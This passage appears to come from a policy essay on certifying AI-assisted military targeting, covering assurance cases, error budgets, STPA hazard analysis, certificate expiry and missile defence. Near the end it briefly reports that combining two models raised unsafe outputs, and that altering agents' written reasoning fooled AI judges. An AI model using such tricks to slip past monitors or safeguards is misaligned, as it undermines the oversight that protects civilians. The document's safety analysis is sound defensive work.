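Planned air strikes leave far more time for checks. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that planners lock the target list 36 hours before the strikes, because a late addition forces changes throughout the schedule. Analysts could use those hours to re-examine every site. With 25 people on duty at any time and 15 minutes per site, they could check 3,600 sites without delaying any aircraft. If AI shortens the planning cycle, this window will shrink. But the same software could quickly find an aircraft another target when a site fails its check, so dropping a doubtful site would disrupt the schedule less.

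The choice of weapon also affects the trade-off between letting a target escape and harming civilians. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical target that is preparing to move when the only munition within reach has a larger blast radius than the planned one. Using it immediately makes escape less likely but increases the harm if civilians are nearby.

A force could set its rules for three kinds of target as follows.

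| Question | Fixed site | Launcher about to leave | Incoming missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the data genuine and the software approved? | Holds the strike | Holds the strike | Staff check before switching the system on |
| Does recent evidence show a military object? | Holds the strike | Holds the strike, but live video is enough | Holds the shot; the evidence is speed and flight path |
| Do other lists or signals mark it as protected? | Holds the strike | Holds the strike | Holds the shot if a friendly signal arrives |
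| Has a second reviewer used different evidence? | Holds the strike | Runs during the flight and holds weapon release | A second sensor, if it can answer in time |
| Has anyone entered the danger area? | Continues until recall is impossible | Continues until recall is impossible | Continues until recall is impossible |

### An assurance case for the whole chain

Someone still has to show that these checks work together, and an assurance case can do this. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) defines an assurance case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use.

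*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into three parts: claims about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence that testers have observed, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. The paper reviews 240 testing practices and concludes that the argument is the weak part for AI agents. Testers may do every required test well and still not know how the system will behave in the field.

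This conclusion is based on published descriptions of systems and methods, not on trials in a headquarters, and it does not cover ordinary vision models. But a kill chain may soon combine those models with the kind of AI the conclusion does cover. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options.

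Richard and colleagues find that public evidence cannot support broad claims about such systems but may support narrow ones as methods mature. Wood and colleagues note that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on its context than on the system. A certificate should therefore cover one use of Maven rather than the whole platform.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI that acts in the physical world, recommends that the main claim name the system and model versions, the tasks, the operating conditions, who has authority, and the acceptable risk. For a list of fixed targets, the claim might be:

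> One command's targeting cell may use version 7 of the platform to propose fixed military sites in desert regions for planned strikes. Analysts must have observed each site in the past two years, and a reviewer must compare it with a recent image. No officer may approve more than four targets an hour. Under these conditions, fewer than 1 in 1,000 approved targets will be civilian sites.

The certificate should also list what it does not cover, such as moving vehicles, snow and cities.

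Smaller claims then support the main one. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) does this for an AI-enabled simulation of UK airspace, with a goal, a description of the context, claims about particular properties, and justifications for choices such as how to measure success. For the target list, the smaller claims would be that the records are current, the detector works in deserts, nobody has altered the software, warnings reach the officer, and reviewers catch errors when checking four targets an hour. The tests of single components supply much of the evidence for these claims.

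Software can enforce some of the conditions. Richard and colleagues describe rules that a program checks just before a model's output becomes an action. The platform could hold a strike order for a site with an expired record until a named senior officer overrides the hold. A program can check a rule such as "observed in the past two years", but "avoid harm to civilians" is too vague for it to check.

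### The error budget

An error budget divides the permitted errors among the parts of the chain. Under the example claim, the whole chain can let through at most one civilian site per 1,000 targets. The figures below are illustrative, but the first matches the earlier estimate for records up to two years old.

| Source of error | Wrong targets per 1,000 before review | Share the reviewer catches | Left after review |
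|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outdated record | 2.0 | 80 percent | 0.40 |
| AI misreads an image | 1.0 | 50 percent | 0.50 |
| Platform attaches another site's image | 0.5 | None | 0.50 |
| **Total** | **3.5** | | **1.40** |

A reviewer who sees the wrong site's image cannot catch that error, however careful they are, so the 80 percent rate does not apply to all 3.5 errors. Applying it to all of them would give a total of 0.7, comfortably within the budget, when the chain actually exceeds it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining evidence without considering such shared causes of failure.

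The budget helps in deciding what to repair. Training reviewers to catch 90 percent of outdated records would lower the total only to 1.2, while reducing image mix-ups from 0.5 to 0.05 per 1,000 would lower it to 0.95. To show the lower mix-up rate, testers would need about 60,000 transfers without a mix-up, which a computer could run overnight.

A total of 0.95 per 1,000 would still be too close to the limit. Testers could measure the whole chain by giving the cell 3,000 realistic proposals with known answers, which would take 25 people three ten-hour days. If no civilian site got through, they could claim a rate below 1 in 1,000. A chain with a true rate of 0.95 per 1,000 would pass this test only about 6 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.2 per 1,000 would pass about 55 percent of the time. Designers therefore need a large margin, or a much longer test that allows a few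 failures.

An error budget also leaves out anything nobody has quantified. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021) makes this criticism of the US military's risk matrix, arguing that hazards people cannot quantify may go unnoticed until an accident. Before Minab, it would have been hard to estimate how likely commanders were to set aside warnings about old records.

### Finding hazards at the interfaces

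Analysts use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for dangerous interactions without estimating how likely they are. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed it from Leveson's theory of accidents, according to *From Silos to Systems* (2024). In that theory, safety depends on controlling the whole system, including its staff and organisations, as well as on preventing parts from failing.

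The *STPA Handbook* sets out four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as the deaths of civilians or friendly troops, or the escape of a target. They then describe the hazards that could lead to these losses, such as "the force strikes a site without current evidence that it is military". The description should avoid the word "unsafe", which leaves open what people must prevent. Reversing this hazard gives a constraint, that the force must have current evidence that a site is military before striking it.

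In the second step, analysts draw a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. In a targeting cell, the officer sends approvals to the strike unit and receives warnings, analysts' remarks and damage reports.

Third, they ask how each order could cause a hazard. There are four possibilities.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives a necessary order | The cell does not cancel a strike after an analyst reports children at the site |
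| Someone gives an order that they should not | An officer approves a site with an expired record |
| The order comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence | An officer approves a strike before the image comparison is finished |
| A continuing order stops too soon or lasts too long | A crew leaves an air defence battery in automatic mode after a raid |

The fourth step is to work out why each problem might occur. An officer might approve an expired record because the platform imported it without its warning, because the screen showed hundreds of warnings, or because a superior said to ignore them. Testers can design a test for each explanation. For example, they could put 100 expired records into the database, count the warnings that reach the officer's screen, and count how many the officer acts on. If testers had done this before the war with Iran, they could have learned whether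 Maven displayed the warnings in the military's databases.

Analysts cannot dismiss a problem just because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may also fail. They still have to consider a lost warning when there is a second reviewer, for example, because that reviewer may be looking at the same screen as the first.

*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applies the same theory to a Patriot crew's shooting down of a British Tornado in 2003. Leveson supervised the thesis, so it is not an independent test of her method, but the case suits it well. The Tornado's crew had noted that their identification switches were set correctly, and the Patriot crew had checked for a friendly signal. Neither crew could tell that the aircraft was failing to identify itself, and examining either crew's procedure alone might not have revealed that gap.

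AI agents can create similar problems without any broken equipment. In an example from Richard and colleagues, three programs plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is sound, but the plans are based on different positions and timings for the same forces, and the conflict appears only when another program combines them. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time by using two models together. With either model alone, the attacker succeeded less than 3 percent of the time.

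STPA gives no error rates, and it depends on people thinking of the right scenarios. *From Silos to Systems* adds that engineers traditionally used it where everyone agreed on what was unsafe, such as an aircraft crashing, and that it needs adapting for AI. Everyone would count a strike on a school as a loss, but officers and lawyers may disagree about how much damage near a real military target is acceptable. *Systems-theoretic process analysis and safety-guided design of military systems* (2017) does apply the method to a future military aircraft, from early design through to operations. A certifier needs both STPA to find dangerous interactions and an error budget to judge how often errors get through.

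### Expiry and withdrawal

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable system, stable evidence and changes at a pace people can manage. AI strains all three assumptions. The certificate should therefore list the events that would invalidate its evidence.

A new software version is an obvious reason to retest a system, but a system can also change without an update. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI system that maintains a picture of ships at sea from one shift to the next. It stores its own inferences alongside real observations without distinguishing between them, so the officer who takes over may treat an old guess as a sighting. Because the version number is the same, normal procedures do not call for a new test.

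One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the system as the testers certified it. Staff regularly run a sample of current inputs through the copy and compare its output with that of the system in use. If the outputs start to differ, staff need to find out what changed.

The certificate for the fixed-site list might expire after six months, or earlier if any of these things happens:

- The force strikes a civilian site that it had identified as military.
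- An officer approves more than four targets an hour.
- A supplier changes a model or a connection between databases.
- Staff find that someone has altered records or that part of the log is missing.
- Reviewers miss too many planted errors.

The last trigger needs a numerical limit. Suppose the certificate is based on reviewers missing 20 percent of outdated records, and the cell plants 60 such records a week to test them. Reviewers would miss 12 a week on average. If the limit is 18 misses, they would reach it by chance in about 4 percent of weeks, or about twice a year. If their miss rate doubled to 40 percent, they would reach it in about 96 percent of weeks. A rise to 30 percent is harder to detect, and one week's test would catch it only a little over half the time.

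Nobody has established good thresholds for the AI systems that Richard and colleagues studied, which they call a primary unresolved issue. They also warn that a rising approval rate could mean either that the recommendations have improved or that officers have stopped checking them. Planting errors among the recommendations helps to distinguish between the two.

Withdrawing a certificate need not shut down the whole kill chain. If snow falls, the force can stop relying on its detector and have analysts identify vehicles themselves. If a database connection fails, officers can continue with sites that analysts confirmed before the failure.

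### Working without the AI

Commanders will hesitate to withdraw a certificate if they have no other way to work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that capable software may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time difficult judgments require. If commanders then cut staff and time, the force will cope less well when the AI fails.

The certificate should therefore set a minimum number of staff and state how fast they can work by hand. Suppose ten officers can approve 40 targets an hour with the software and 20 without it. A list of 200 targets would take them five hours with the software and ten by hand, and the commander should know the ten-hour figure before the war.

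### Logs

For each target, the log should contain the software versions, the date of the last observation, the warnings on the screen, how long the officer spent on it, and the name of anyone who overrode a block.

Richard and colleagues describe tools that record every exchange between a model and its data sources, so that investigators can replay a decision with the same inputs. A replay can reproduce only what the tool recorded, but it would still help an inquiry establish what an officer saw on the screen.

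### Fixed sites and missile defence

A certificate for missile defence would look very different.

| Part of the certificate | Fixed-site list | Missile defence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | Fewer than 1 civilian site per 1,000 approved targets | Stops a stated share of missiles; fires on fewer than 1 in 100,000 friendly or civilian aircraft within range |
| Permitted use | Planned strikes in tested regions | Automatic fire within a defined zone during an attack |
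| Human decision | An officer approves each target | A crew turns automatic mode on and off and can stop a shot |
| Time for checks | Hours or days | Seconds |
| Main interface hazard | A warning does not reach the officer | A friendly aircraft's signal or the wider air picture does not reach the battery |
| Evidence | Sampled records, planted errors and trials of the whole cell | Mostly simulations, with some live firings |
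| Fallback | Staff check fewer sites by hand | The crew approves each shot |

In missile defence, a check that takes longer than the missile's flight is useless. *L* is then close to one, and *V* includes the lives of the people under attack. Certifiers therefore have to do most of their work before the battery is switched on.

The share of hostile objects in the sky matters as much as the equipment. For the same battery and software, a certificate could permit automatic fire during a heavy missile attack but require a crew's approval when most aircraft are friendly, as they were over Iraq in 2003.

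The two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in that war amount to about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties. To show a rate below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 trials without an error. They could run that many only in simulation, and the result would depend on how well the simulation reproduced failed transponders, radar interference and missing communications equipment.

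### Problems with certification

A certificate could make people too confident. Whoever writes an assurance case usually wants the system approved, and so has a reason to look for favourable evidence. The Nimrod aircraft that exploded over Afghanistan had a safety case. A separate team should therefore write the argument against approval, and the official who signs should have to answer it. The West Point cadets relied more on an adviser that researchers described as well tested. That extra reliance is useful in conditions the tests covered but dangerous in others, so it would be more helpful for the platform to display a message such as "not tested in snow" than a permanent green mark.

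Much of the certificate has to be classified, because a public list of the conditions in which a detector fails would help an enemy hide launchers. But a government could still publish the type of use, the office that signed, the expiry date, the number of overrides, and whether anyone has withdrawn the certificate, since none of these details would help an enemy hide. Inspectors from outside the command and members of Congress with the necessary clearance could read the rest. Secrecy also makes current practice hard to judge, and Richard and colleagues acknowledge that classified programmes may already have filled some of the gaps they found.

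Enemies also adapt. Makers of self-driving cars can specify the roads, speeds and weather for which they have tested a car, but Richard and colleagues doubt that commanders can describe a battlefield in the same way. Certificates should expire sooner where an enemy can easily influence the data, and the affected part of a certificate should be suspended as soon as a new form of deception appears. An enemy might even try to get a certificate withdrawn, perhaps by filling public maps with false schools. The force can then set the maps aside and keep the rest of the certificate valid.

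Finally, certification could keep useful software from troops, including updates that are safer than the versions they replace. But staff do not have to repeat every test for each update. A new language model for summarising reports does not change the age of the site records, so the evidence about their age remains valid. Testers need to examine the model, its connections and the way officers use its summaries. They can also agree in advance which small changes need no new approval, as US regulators allow for some medical devices.

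While the tests continue, a temporary certificate could allow the new model to suggest places for a drone to look but not targets for a strike. Language models might also speed up the review, and *LLMs as Judges* explores their use in checking assurance cases, but the models should not make the final decision. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which AI judges graded the work of other AI agents. Changing the agents' written reasoning, but not their actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent.
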